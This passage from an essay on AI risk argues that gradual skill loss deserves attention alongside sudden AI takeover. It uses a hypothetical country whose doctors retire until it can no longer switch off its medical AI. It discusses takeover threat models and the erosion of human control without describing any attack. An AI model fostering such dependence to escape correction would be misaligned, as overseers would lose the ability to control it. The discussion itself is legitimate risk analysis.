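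Davidson also thinks that people can deal with gradual problems as they appear, so sudden takeovers deserve more attention now. This is reasonable for visible changes, such as falling wages, but less so for skills, which can decline unnoticed. The players who had used AI thought they were doing better than they were, and in the hospital example, the first sign of trouble comes after half of the experienced doctors have retired.

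Finally, people can depend on a technology without losing control of it, as almost everyone does with electricity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* similarly argues that people who delegate decisions may still have the right to overrule them, an alternative to use, and institutions able to change the arrangement. By this test, the imaginary country is only dependent in year 10, because it could switch off the AI and send its patients back to experienced doctors. By year 50, it still has the right to switch off the AI, but there are no doctors left to treat the patients.
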